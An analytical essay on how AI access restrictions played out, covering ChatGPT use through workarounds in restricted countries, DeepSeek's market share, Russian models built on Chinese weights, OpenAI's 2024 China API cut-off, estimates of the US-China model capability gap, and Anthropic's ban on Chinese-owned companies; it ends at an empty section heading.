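Most leading American developers thus accepted the code, which supports the defenders. But they gave up little by signing. The AI Act applies to a company whether it signs or not, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* states that one that doesn't sign must prove compliance in another way. Bertuzzi reported that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had also published safety frameworks before the code existed, so the code partly restated their existing practice.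 Stronger evidence would be a safety practice that a company adopted because of the code and then applied to models worldwide.

Meta's refusal gives the critics less support than it seems to. Meta had excluded European developers from Llama over data protection ten months before the code appeared, and Apple's complaint was about competition law. The European rules that demonstrably delayed products in these cases were those on data protection and competition, not AI safety. xAI called the code's copyright provisions "clearly over-reach" in a statement published in The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), but even it acknowledged that part of the code promotes safety.

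The size of the European market probably matters less to Chinese developers who release their weights for free. They earn nothing directly from European downloads, and the EU cannot recall the copies. CFG points out that OpenAI delayed an open-weight model for extra safety tests, while DeepSeek and Alibaba released comparable models without presenting equivalent evaluations. A European company that replaced Llama with an Alibaba model still had a supplier that had not signed the code. Mistral had signed, but its model was weaker.

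## AI use in countries where American chatbots are not offered

European developers who lost access to Llama could still use GPT and Claude, but OpenAI does not officially offer its models in China, Russia, Iran, Belarus or Cuba, and its American competitors mostly don't either. Some people in these countries use ChatGPT anyway, through VPNs, borrowed accounts or resellers. Others use a chatbot from elsewhere, or none. Scientific papers provide the best evidence on people who get around the restrictions, and Microsoft's estimates of AI use around the world give a rougher picture of everyone else.

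### ChatGPT's traces in scientific papers

In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy searched for ChatGPT's style in preprints, papers that scientists post online before a journal has reviewed them. Early versions of ChatGPT overused certain words, such as "delve" and "intricate". The researchers took abstracts written before ChatGPT existed, had it polish each one, and trained a classifier to tell the polished version from the original. It averages the probabilities from four standard methods and counts an abstract as polished if the average is above 50%.

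On abstracts it had not seen, the classifier was right 97% of the time in biology and medicine and 94% of the time on arXiv, a site used mostly for computer science, physics and mathematics. GPTZero, a commercial detector, scored 96% and 88%, and its competitor ZeroGPT did little better than chance. A more realistic test used 70 journal papers whose authors had declared that AI helped with the writing, mixed with older papers from the same journals. The classifier was right almost 99% of the time, while both commercial detectors missed more than three-quarters of the declared papers.

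Bao and colleagues then ran the classifier on about 234,000 preprints from bioRxiv and medRxiv, the main sites for biology and medicine, and 106,000 from arXiv. They counted a preprint as restricted only if all its authors worked in countries without legal access, so a co-author with legal access could not explain the result. More than 80% of the restricted preprints came from China. By August 2023, scientists had used ChatGPT on about 12.6% of all abstracts, with rates of 22% for China and 11% for countries with legal access.

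The paper's summary gives the difference as "7.7% higher usage in restricted countries" without specifying whether this is relative or in percentage points. It is almost certainly in percentage points, because a relative increase of 7.7% would only raise usage from 12% to about 13%, and the gap in biology and medicine was much larger. After adjusting for field and month, Bao and colleagues found that biology and medicine authors in restricted countries were 7.5 to 7.9 points more likely to have used ChatGPT, depending on how they assigned a paper to a country. On arXiv the gap was only 2.2 to 2.8 points, so the 7.7 figure applies to biomedical papers and would overstate the gap in computer science or physics about threefold.

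Chinese chatbots cannot explain the early part of this gap, because Baidu's Ernie Bot, the first major one, did not open to the general public until August 31, 2023.

The first ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch are an even cleaner test, because the public had no other major chatbot to use. In biology and medicine, there was no difference between the two groups. On arXiv, measured use was 2 to 3 percentage points lower among authors in restricted countries, but most of that difference came from classifier bias rather than the restriction. The classifier had also flagged fewer arXiv papers from those countries before ChatGPT existed (2.8% against 4.5%), when nearly every flag must have been a mistake. The same bias means that the later arXiv gap was probably somewhat larger than 2 to 3 points.

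### English editing and hidden use

Chinese scientists have more reason than British ones to want help with English. If demand in China was very high, the restriction could have cut AI use there sharply and still left it higher than in Britain. Bao and colleagues therefore compared Asian countries with and without access, leaving out Singapore, the Philippines, India and Pakistan, where English is an official language or the language of education. Use was still 2.2 points higher in the restricted countries.

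This is a good check, but it proves less than Bao and colleagues conclude. They find no evidence that use in restricted countries would have been higher without the restrictions, but the comparison shows only that China did not fall below countries such as South Korea. If Chinese scientists wanted ChatGPT more than Korean scientists did, for example because they were under more pressure to publish in English, use in China might have reached 30% without the restrictions. The gap in the Asian comparison is also much smaller than the gap in biology and medicine, which suggests that demand for English editing explains part of the biomedical gap. We can't tell how much, because the Asian comparison pools biomedical papers with arXiv papers, where the gap was already small.

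The classifier also detects AI use only in the writing of abstracts, so an American who has ChatGPT write code but writes the abstract alone counts as a non-user. Native English speakers may also be better at removing the words that reveal AI use. Discover Magazine's *ChatGPT Has Changed the Way Scientists Write Scientific Papers. Here's How* raises this possibility about a separate analysis of medical papers from 2024, which also found more AI help in countries where English is not the first language.

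The scientific publisher Elsevier surveyed researchers and clinicians on whether they used AI for work. The Decoder reported that 39% in China did, compared with 30% in the United States and 22% in India. This supports the finding that Chinese scientists were not behind in using AI. But the question covered any AI tool, so some of the 39% may have been using Chinese ones.

Scientists can also get around a restriction more easily than most users. They can polish an abstract in minutes on a friend's account, and if the account stops working a week later, the paper is already finished. Hospitals and banks need more dependable access. The study is strong evidence that OpenAI's restriction failed to keep ChatGPT from Chinese scientists in 2023, but it provides very little evidence about Chinese hospitals.

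### DeepSeek's share of the market

Outside science, many people in these countries appear to use DeepSeek. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates that DeepSeek had 89% of the market in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (Ground News) puts its share in Iran and Syria at 23% to 25%.

These are large shares of mostly small markets. The last column below multiplies each share by Microsoft's estimate of how many working-age people used any AI. This calculation assumes that "market share" means a share of users, which Microsoft does not state.

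| Country | Working-age people using AI, second half of 2025 | DeepSeek's share | Implied share of working-age people using DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 16.3% | 89% | 14.5% |
| Belarus | 8.4% | 56% | 4.7% |
| Russia | 8.0% | 43% | 3.4% |
| Cuba | 6.1% | 49% | 3.0% |
| Iran | 10.7% | 23–25% | about 2.6% |

Microsoft gives no separate method for the market shares, but they presumably come from the same data as its figures for AI use. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains how Microsoft calculates the AI use figures. Microsoft uses data from Windows computers to find the share of users who visit any of 19 AI services. It multiplies this by the estimated share of people who have a computer or tablet, then scales the result up for phones using each country's ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic. For example, if 30% of Windows users in a country visit AI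 services and 40% of adults have a computer, the estimate is 12% before the adjustment for phones.

The method is least reliable for the countries this section covers. Misra and colleagues warn that their data are limited for Russia and Iran, and to some extent for China. Their list of services includes two Russian assistants, Alice and GigaChat, but not ByteDance's Doubao, one of the most popular chatbots in China. If Microsoft used the same list to calculate market shares, its 89% figure for DeepSeek in China is too high. DeepSeek's share in Russia may also be too high, because many Russians use Alice on phones and smart speakers, which Windows data don't cover. Microsoft competes with DeepSeek, though it has no obvious reason to exaggerate DeepSeek's success.

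Even if the shares are roughly right, the absence of American services is only one reason for them. DeepSeek's chatbot is free and needs no credit card, which matters in Russia, where Visa and Mastercard have suspended their services. According to ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026), it also tended to be popular where it was the default chatbot on phones from Chinese companies such as Huawei. Microsoft estimates that Africans use DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions, even though OpenAI serves most of Africa. The absence of OpenAI also doesn't explain why DeepSeek's share in Iran is less than half its share in Belarus, since OpenAI has excluded both countries for the same length of time.

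### Whether fewer people use AI

If workarounds and DeepSeek had fully replaced the American chatbots, people in restricted countries would use AI about as much as people in similar countries with access. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) allows a crude comparison. Income is the obvious characteristic to match on because it is closely related to AI use worldwide.

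Comparisons between neighbouring countries can suggest that the restrictions have a large effect on AI use or almost none, depending on which neighbour is chosen. In early 2026, 9.5% of working-age people in Russia used AI, compared with 15.9% in Kazakhstan, which has a similar income per person and about the same share of people online. But the figure was only 9.4% in Ukraine, although ChatGPT has been available in most of the country since February 2023. The war and lower incomes may explain Ukraine's low figure, and both make it a poor match for Russia. Iran's 12.6% was less than half of Jordan's 29.7%, at nearly the same income, but almost identical to Iraq's 12.5%.

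Measurement error could also be larger than these differences. According to AIport's *AI Diffusion or AI Visibility*, official Chinese statistics for 2025 show that about 36.5% of the population used generative AI, more than double Microsoft's figure. Where few people agree to share their data, Microsoft blends a country's own figure with the world average. If it did so for Russia, whose figure is below that average, the adjustment would have made the gap look smaller.

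Before DeepSeek's breakthrough in January 2025, about 8% of working-age Chinese people used AI by Misra and colleagues' measure. Within months the figure had reached 20%, while American use stayed at around 25%. If everyone in China who wanted a good chatbot had already been using ChatGPT through a VPN, DeepSeek would have replaced that use without adding so many users. So a large part of the public seems to have lacked a good chatbot, even though scientists had access to one. Some of the rise may be people moving from services that Microsoft doesn't count, and some people may have started using AI because DeepSeek was famous and free. I still put more weight on this jump than on any comparison between neighbouring countries, because most of the method's flaws were the same before and after.

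Everyday AI use in the other restricted countries is catching up with the rest of the world, though the restrictions may still be holding it down. From the first half of 2025 to early 2026, the share of people using AI rose by 31% in Iran, 28% in Belarus and 25% in Russia, compared with 18% worldwide.

### Russia's own models

Russia tried to build domestic substitutes early. Sber, a state-controlled bank, opened its GigaChat model to testers in April 2023, and the search company Yandex added YandexGPT to its assistant Alice a month later. Both companies had the advantage of models fluent in Russian and millions of existing customers.

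Russian AI developers had far less computing power than their competitors. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to Russia since the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and chips that arrive through other countries cost more. Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) reports that the United States and China together have 85.6 gigawatts of data centre capacity, about 86% of the world's total. That leaves around 14 gigawatts for all other countries, including Russia.

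The most expensive step in building a model is normally the initial training on an enormous quantity of text, which takes thousands of chips for weeks or months. Russian developers can skip most of it by starting from Chinese open-weight models, then devote their limited computing power to Russian text, instructions and their own uses. T-Bank, a large Russian online bank, built its T-Lite and T-Pro models on Alibaba's Qwen, and Yandex has acknowledged that it started YandexGPT 5 Pro from Qwen weights too. Sber released the weights of GigaChat 3 Ultra in November 2025 and says it trained the model from scratch, though the design closely follows one of DeepSeek's.

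Few studies measure these models against the frontier. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found that only seven countries had a model among the top 200: the United States, China, France, South Korea, the United Kingdom, Canada and Israel. Russia's absence suggests a wide gap, but it could also mean that nobody had submitted the Russian models for testing. The ranking dates from when GPT-5 was the leading model, so it probably leaves out GigaChat 3 Ultra.

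By a rough estimate, models built on Chinese weights are around ten months behind the frontier in capability. This estimate adds two delays. Microsoft put China's best model 5.3 months behind the frontier, according to Campus Technology. Yandex then presented YandexGPT 5 Pro in February 2025, about five months after Alibaba released Qwen 2.5 in September 2024. The true gap may well be larger, because Yandex started from a medium-sized Qwen model rather than the best Chinese one. A Russian company that can work with the original Chinese model avoids the second delay, which makes a Russian-built version less useful to it. Better performance in Russian and local support may still be reason enough to choose one.

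In China, the most popular replacement for ChatGPT was domestic, so we cannot tell whether people wanted a Chinese model or the best one they could get. These motives can be distinguished in Russia, where people could choose between assistants from the country's largest technology companies and a foreign one, and a great many chose the foreign one. Developers likewise used Chinese weights, even when they wanted to sell a Russian product.

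Being shut out of ChatGPT was not enough by itself to produce a leading AI industry in Russia, which also weakens the argument that it created China's. OpenAI excluded both countries from the start, and Russia had good engineers and an established search company, yet no Russian model is known to have come close to the frontier. Exclusion could still have helped in China, which had far more chips, money and customers than Russia. Russia was also losing engineers to emigration during the war.

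This reliance on Chinese weights also matters for safety, because the Russian company that runs the model, not Alibaba or OpenAI, decides whether to monitor it for misuse.

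## OpenAI's 2024 withdrawal from China and the Chinese substitutes

China had more chips, money and customers than Russia, and by 2024 it had an AI industry ready to compete for the customers OpenAI turned away. OpenAI had never offered ChatGPT in China, and Chinese authorities had cracked down on foreign AI services, but many Chinese developers still built products on OpenAI's models through its API. OpenAI began blocking that traffic on July 9, 2024.

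### The cut-off and the migration offers

*Alibaba, Baidu, Other Chinese AI Firms Rush to Fill Gap* (Dou, 2024) reports that OpenAI warned developers by email less than two weeks before the withdrawal. OpenAI's list of 188 supported countries and regions already left out mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau, but the company had not strictly enforced this exclusion against API users. *OpenAI's ban on Chinese access to ChatGPT to spur growth* (South China Morning Post, 2024) describes developers in China using VPNs or the API to get past the restrictions.

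The block was far from complete. Caixin Global's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024) reports that Chinese developers whose software ran on servers abroad noticed no immediate effect. *OpenAI's cut of China's access to its API service* (2024), from the state-run Global Times, cites a Microsoft spokesperson who said that eligible customers in China could still use OpenAI's models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, from data centres outside the country. Azure was reportedly the only legal way to use them in China. The block therefore mainly affected smaller developers who had paid OpenAI directly, while companies large enough for an Azure contract lost little.

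Chinese companies immediately competed for these developers. Zhipu AI, a Beijing start-up now called Z.ai, was the first, offering heavy users membership benefits and technical support under a "special house-moving plan". Alibaba offered 22 million free tokens and help with moving software. API providers charge by the token, a short piece of text equal to about three-quarters of an English word. Dou counted nearly ten other AI companies with similar offers, including Baidu, iFlytek and Moonshot.

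Alibaba's 22 million free tokens were enough to test a replacement, but not to run a busy product for long. As input to GPT-4o, they would have cost $110 at OpenAI's price of $5 per million, and Alibaba's own prices were much lower. The start-up Baichuan promised that switching could take as little as five minutes. This was realistic for simple applications because several Chinese providers had copied the format of OpenAI's API, so a developer only had to change the web address, access key and model name. Developers of complicated products would also have to rewrite and retest their prompts.

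The replacements were also weaker. In late June 2024 iFlytek launched a model that it presented as equal to GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI had released GPT-4 Turbo almost eight months earlier and had since followed it with GPT-4o. iFlytek's chairman, Liu Qingfeng, told reporters, "We must admit the gap."

### Estimates of the lag

Two years later, Chinese models lagged American ones by about as much as before, at least by some measures. Epoch AI finds that the gap has averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14 months. Every model at the top of Epoch's index in that period came from the United States.

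An average over several years hides how much estimates of a single model's lag can differ. DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which tests AI models for the US government, put it about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's technical report gave a lag of "approximately 3 to 6 months", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026). The blogger yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, matched open-weight models to closed ones on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and got only 2.2 months.

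| Source of the estimate | What it rests on | Comparable American model | Lag of V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's test results, as CAISI reads them | Tests that DeepSeek chose | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis index | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| DeepSeek's technical report | DeepSeek's overall judgement | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 to 6 months |
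| AISI | 70 short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI | Long attack on a simulated network | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| CAISI | Tests in five fields, some of them private | GPT-5 | About 8 months |

The estimates at the top of the table rely on public tests or tests the developer selected. Those at the bottom use longer tasks or questions that DeepSeek could not have seen.

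### Public and private tests

Public test questions can end up in a model's training data, and developers can tune a model to do well on that kind of question. Private tests prevent the first problem and make the second harder. CAISI gave V4 Pro two private tests. One was PortBench, CAISI's own unpublished test, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. The other was a restricted set of abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, an independent organisation. V4 Pro scored 44% on PortBench and 46% on the puzzles, while GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, scored 78% and 79%.

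The pattern also appears outside government. *How far behind are open models?* compares open-weight and closed models on 17 tests, eight of them private. Open-weight models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind on the public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. Developers may have trained on the public questions, or the private tests may measure different skills, such as long programming tasks, on which open-weight models are weaker anyway. Either way, a buyer with a new kind of problem should expect results closer to those on the private tests.

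### Human votes

Stanford University's AI Index reported a gap of 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models in March 2026. According to Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led with 1,503 points, ahead of ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0.

These scores come from Arena, a website where people see two anonymous answers to the same request and vote for the better one. As with chess ratings, only the difference between two scores is meaningful. A lead of 400 points makes the odds of winning a vote ten to one. The 2.7% gap amounts to about 40 points, so voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. The 56% is informative, but the 2.7% is close to meaningless, because adding 1,000 points to every score would shrink it to 1.6% without changing the predicted votes.

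Votes measure how much people like an answer, which matters for a chatbot company. But most everyday requests don't need a frontier model, and voters often can't tell which of two fluent answers is correct, so a model can win nearly half the votes while failing many difficult programming tasks. The Stanford figures also don't show steady Chinese progress, since DeepSeek's R1 had come within 0.4% of the leading American model in February 2025.

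### Matching dates

To express a lag in months, researchers usually find the American model with the most similar score and count the time between the two releases. The Chinese model's score often falls between those of two American models. On Epoch AI's index, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored just above GPT-5, which was more than eight months older, and just below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was five months older. Either lag is defensible, but counting from Gemini 3 Pro favors Moonshot because it treats K2.6 as having reached a score it did not quite reach.

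*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) puts the average lag of open-weight models at four months, or 8 points. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has been advancing by 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points take about seven months. The measured lag is probably shorter than seven months because capability rises in jumps as new models are released.

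In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) distinguishes two gaps that the phrase "months behind" tends to conflate. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the American frontier was at the current Chinese level. The forward-looking gap is how long China will take to reach the current American level. The forward-looking gap is a forecast, and it can be much longer than the backward-looking gap if American progress is speeding up. Nearly all published estimates are of the backward-looking gap.

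### From points to odds

CAISI also reports capability as a score. It estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together. In this method, the chance that a model solves a task depends only on the model's ability minus the task's difficulty. Every additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a model that solves a task half the time has odds of 1.

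GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. Each 200-point difference triples the odds, so the 460-point gap gave GPT-5.5 about 12.5 times V4 Pro's odds on any given task (3^2.3 ≈ 12.5).

- On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5's odds are 12.5, and it succeeds about 93% of the time.
- On a task that V4 Pro solves 10% of the time, its odds are 1 to 9, or 0.11. GPT-5.5's odds are about 1.4, and it succeeds about 58% of the time.
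- On a task that V4 Pro solves 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 succeeds about 99% of the time.

An eight-month lag therefore matters little on easy work but a great deal on work near the limit of the weaker model's ability. This is one reason a company that summarises documents may regard Chinese models as equal to American ones, while a company that needs an agent to finish long programming tasks does not.

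The calculation relies on CAISI's statistical model, which assumes that GPT-5.5 has the same advantage in every field. The separate results vary much more. Both models scored 96% on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, and V4 Pro beat Claude Opus 4.6 on a test of scientific reasoning. The five fields have equal weight in the overall score, but the published results for hacking and abstract reasoning each come from a single test, and V4 Pro did badly on both. For a chemist who wanted help with calculations, the lag would be much shorter than eight months.

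### Criticism of CAISI

CAISI belongs to a government that wants American companies to win. A commenter in the online discussion *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* offered an uncharitable reading of its report, that American models do best on tests "that only the US government can run". The commenter thought it more likely that DeepSeek had tuned V4 Pro for public tests. The commenter's more serious point was that software agents' results depend heavily on the tools and settings the tester provides. A tester who looks harder for faults when an American model fails than when a Chinese one does can unintentionally bias the result.

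CAISI had anticipated part of this. It says it committed to its tests in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did poorly. It used the settings DeepSeek recommends, gave the models the same budgets and tools, and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on one science test to check that it was running the model properly.

These precautions rule out selecting tests by their results, but a set of tests chosen in advance can still favour one side, and outsiders can't check PortBench until CAISI publishes it. Reproducing a score on a question-and-answer test also doesn't show that the agents were set up equally well. V4 Pro's hacking score is less reliable still because CAISI estimated it from only part of the test.

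Still, the eight-month estimate is unlikely to be the result of American bias. The ARC puzzles are not the government's, and *How far behind are open models?* found a gap in the same range on private tests. These results suggest that V4 Pro was five to eight months behind on demanding work and two to five months behind on the kinds of work that public tests cover well.

### Kimi K3 and later evaluations

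Moonshot announced its next model, Kimi K3, on July 16, 2026, and for a few weeks many commentators thought that China had caught up. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasted the model with estimates of a six-to-12-month American lead, which had comforted American policymakers. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

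K3 did lead in one area, front-end code, which runs the part of a website that users see. The Decoder reported that K3 came first in Arena's ranking for this kind of code, with 1,679 points against 1,631 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. It was the first Chinese model to top that ranking. But on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of expert mathematics problems, K3 solved about 39%, while some models from OpenAI and Anthropic solved close to 90%.

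K3 looked better in Moonshot's own results than in either comparison. Of the 35 tests that Moonshot published, K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Scaling01 points out that 24 of these tests covered images or agents and none covered hacking or serious mathematics. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, suspected that Moonshot had tuned K3 to the tests to the detriment of its other abilities. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes directly with Moonshot, but the FrontierMath result is consistent with his suspicion.

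The best overall estimates put Moonshot's Kimi K3 four to six months behind American models. Scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 for K3 on Epoch AI's index, which placed it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind when compared with individual American models and about six months behind the trend. The Artificial Analysis index gave lower figures, 1.2 to 1.6 months by the first method and 2.9 by the second, but 58% of its weight goes to agents and short programming tasks, which are Moonshot's strengths. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz estimated the lag at four months or more, with a median guess of six.

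The projected gap was longer. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026, and Scaling01 projected that a Chinese model would match it in March 2027, 11 months later. The trends for Moonshot and Z.ai alone, however, pointed to late December 2026.

Governments tested K3 only on hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. On average, K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 finished the attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two best American models finished it in six and seven. The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models ran code of their own choosing, the most serious outcome, in about 20 cases, and K3 did so in none.

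K3 was nevertheless a clear advance on earlier Chinese models. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released only a month before, had reached step 11 of the same attack. AISI had found that earlier open-weight models lagged by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The joint assessment did not estimate K3's lag in months.

ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence measured a gap of 9% in May and 6% in June. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of about 3% by October, after DeepSeek had released V4.1 Flash. The direction agrees with AISI's findings, but the size of the gap is hard to interpret. On a test with a maximum score of 100%, the gap shrinks as both sides approach the maximum, even if the leader has moved on to problems that the test doesn't contain.

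China Daily, which is state-run, also quotes Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who thinks China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and has been two to three months behind since. Epoch AI's figures support neither estimate, and the longest lag it measured was 14 months. Other Chinese experts in the same article were more cautious and named difficult reasoning, advanced chips and original research as weaknesses. The lag may also grow again. Ahmed (2026) reported in late November, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that chip controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

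### Whether the withdrawal spurred Chinese AI

Zhou Hongyi, chairman of the security company 360, wrote in June 2024 that OpenAI's departure would only accelerate the growth of Chinese models. 360 had its own model to sell, and its shares rose 6.9% that day, while iFlytek's rose 7.8%. In April 2023, shares in Chinese companies linked to ChatGPT had fallen after OpenAI banned some Chinese users, according to Caixin Global. By June 2024, investors seem to have decided that Chinese companies could gain from OpenAI's absence, though the two reports may not cover the same companies. Share prices also reflect expected sales, which can rise even if the models don't improve.

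The developers and users who spoke to Global Times generally expected the cut-off to have little effect, because OpenAI's products had never been officially available. Some also expected it to make Chinese developers work harder. Although a measure that hardly changes the market gives companies little new reason to compete, the two views are compatible if the cut-off served as a warning. A company that had planned to depend on American models for years might have changed its plans even if it could still use those models through Azure.

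Much of the growth was already under way. Alibaba had launched its first chatbot model in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared. By March 2024 China had more than 200 large language models, and the authorities had approved 117 for public release. Developers were also in a price war, in which Baidu gave away its less powerful models. The migration offers of June extended this price war to a new group of customers.

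DeepSeek fits the claim particularly badly. It had released V2, the cheap model that set off the price war, in May 2024. Its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, funded its research, so it did not need revenue from OpenAI's former customers to develop R1.

Zhipu and Moonshot are better candidates, because both courted those customers and later built some of China's best models. But customers who moved from OpenAI can have paid for only a small part of the development. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and Fortune (2026) reports that Z.ai's total revenue was $106 million in 2025, the first full year after the cut-off. Investors paid for most of the development. They may have been more willing to do so because OpenAI was absent, but it had been absent since 2022, and China's own rules would have kept it out of the consumer market anyway.

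Chinese state investment also began before OpenAI's withdrawal. Stanford's AI Index, as summarised by Caixin Global, puts investment by Chinese government funds at $184 billion between 2000 and 2023. In a report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the Republican chairs of two US House committees describe the free release of Chinese models as a deliberate strategy backed by state policy and capital. The chairs want Congress to act against these models and have reason to stress the government's role, but the state support is not in doubt. They also attribute much of China's apparent progress to distillation from American models. If they are right, Chinese developers benefited more from continued access to those models than from losing it.

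Chip controls may have both slowed and spurred Chinese AI. In the Council on Foreign Relations article, Chris McGuire argues that they helped the United States build its lead of about seven months. DeepSeek admitted that it lacked the chips to serve V4 Pro to most customers, and American officials say that it trained the model on smuggled chips. Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China's burgeoning AI efforts* (2026) reports that other analysts see K3 as a sign of the controls' limits. Scarce chips also gave Chinese developers a strong reason to find cheaper ways to train and run models. If restrictions spurred Chinese AI, the chip controls of October 2022 are a more plausible cause than the API cut-off, because they affected every large developer and left no convenient alternative like Azure.

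The timing of Chinese progress also doesn't suggest that the July 2024 withdrawal caused it. By yaroslavvb's measure, open-weight models were furthest behind in December 2024, at almost ten months, although developers had already had five months to respond. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. On Epoch AI's index, R1 scores between o1-mini and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning models, which came out four months and one month earlier. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI had just shown that this approach worked, and DeepSeek found its own way to do it. This explains such a sudden jump much better than a change in API access does.

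The cut-off probably moved some small developers to Chinese providers sooner than they would have switched otherwise. There is no good evidence that it made Chinese models better. A researcher could test the first claim by comparing how quickly companies with an Azure contract, which kept access to OpenAI's models, and smaller developers, which lost it, took up Chinese models after July 9. Because the two groups differ in size and budget, the comparison would need a baseline of which models each group used before the cut-off. Public code on GitHub would provide some of this data, since code usually includes the name of the API it calls.

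Hong Kong would make an even better test. OpenAI excluded it along with the mainland, but the Great Firewall does not cover it, so a change there would be easier to attribute to OpenAI than to Beijing. Developers in Singapore, who kept their access, could be the comparison group. The test would measure how users responded but not whether local frontier models improved, because Hong Kong has no frontier developer.

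Any effect of OpenAI's withdrawal on Chinese models would have to appear in their developers' budgets. The claim that there was such an effect would have real support if Alibaba or Zhipu had approved more spending on training in the summer of 2024 than it had planned that spring, and had given OpenAI's decision as the reason.

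## Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned companies

In July 2024, OpenAI blocked traffic from China, but Chinese companies could still use its models through offices abroad. In September 2025, Anthropic tried to close this route to its own models by refusing to serve Chinese-owned companies anywhere. Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who works on the AI industry, called it the first formal, public ban of this kind by a major American AI company, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*.

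Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force a company to share data. If so, it hardly matters whether the staff who use Claude work in Hangzhou or Singapore, because the parent company can pass on whatever they build. Anthropic also worried that Chinese companies would use Claude to compete worldwide with companies from the United States and its allies.

The ban put hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue at risk, according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025). Anthropic probably believes at least part of its argument for the ban, since it was willing to give up this much money. But the ban also excluded potential competitors, and a firm stance on China may help Anthropic in Washington. The loss may be smaller than estimated, since some employees of excluded companies kept paying for Claude as individuals.

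### How the ownership test works

Anthropic bars any company whose ownership puts it under the control of an unsupported country. The clearest case is a company more than 50% owned by companies headquartered in such a country. The location of the headquarters matters because large Chinese companies often register outside China. Alibaba's parent company, for example, is registered in the Cayman Islands but run from Hangzhou.

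Suppose that a company headquartered in Shanghai owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 70% of a software company in Berlin. The Singapore company is clearly excluded. For the Berlin company, the answer depends on how Anthropic counts an indirect stake:

- If it multiplies the stakes, the Shanghai company owns 42% of the Berlin company (60% × 70%), which is below the limit.
- If it follows the majority owner at each step, the Singapore company counts as Chinese, and so does its whole 70% stake. The Berlin company is then excluded.

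Anthropic's announcement gives no formula for indirect ownership. Its wording about control favours tracing ownership through the majority owner at each step, since the Shanghai company can outvote the other shareholders at both. American sanctions rules also trace ownership this way.

If the Shanghai company owned exactly 50% of the Singapore company, neither subsidiary would be over the limit. Anthropic could still exclude both by arguing that the Shanghai company controls the joint venture in practice. This flexibility makes the rule harder to evade, but it also makes it harder for customers to know whether they are allowed to use Claude.

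To apply the test, Anthropic needs to know who a customer's shareholders are. Private companies in many countries don't disclose their shareholders, and ownership can change with each round of investment. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud company, that company may know more about the customer than Anthropic does. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI* noted that Anthropic had not explained how it would enforce the rule in such cases.

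The test can also give odd results. Read literally, it excludes Volvo Cars, a Swedish carmaker majority-owned by the Chinese group Geely. But a company in Singapore that a Chinese billionaire owns personally falls below the 50% limit, because the limit counts only shares owned by companies. Anthropic would have to rely on its broader wording about control to exclude such a company.

### How Chinese companies kept using Claude

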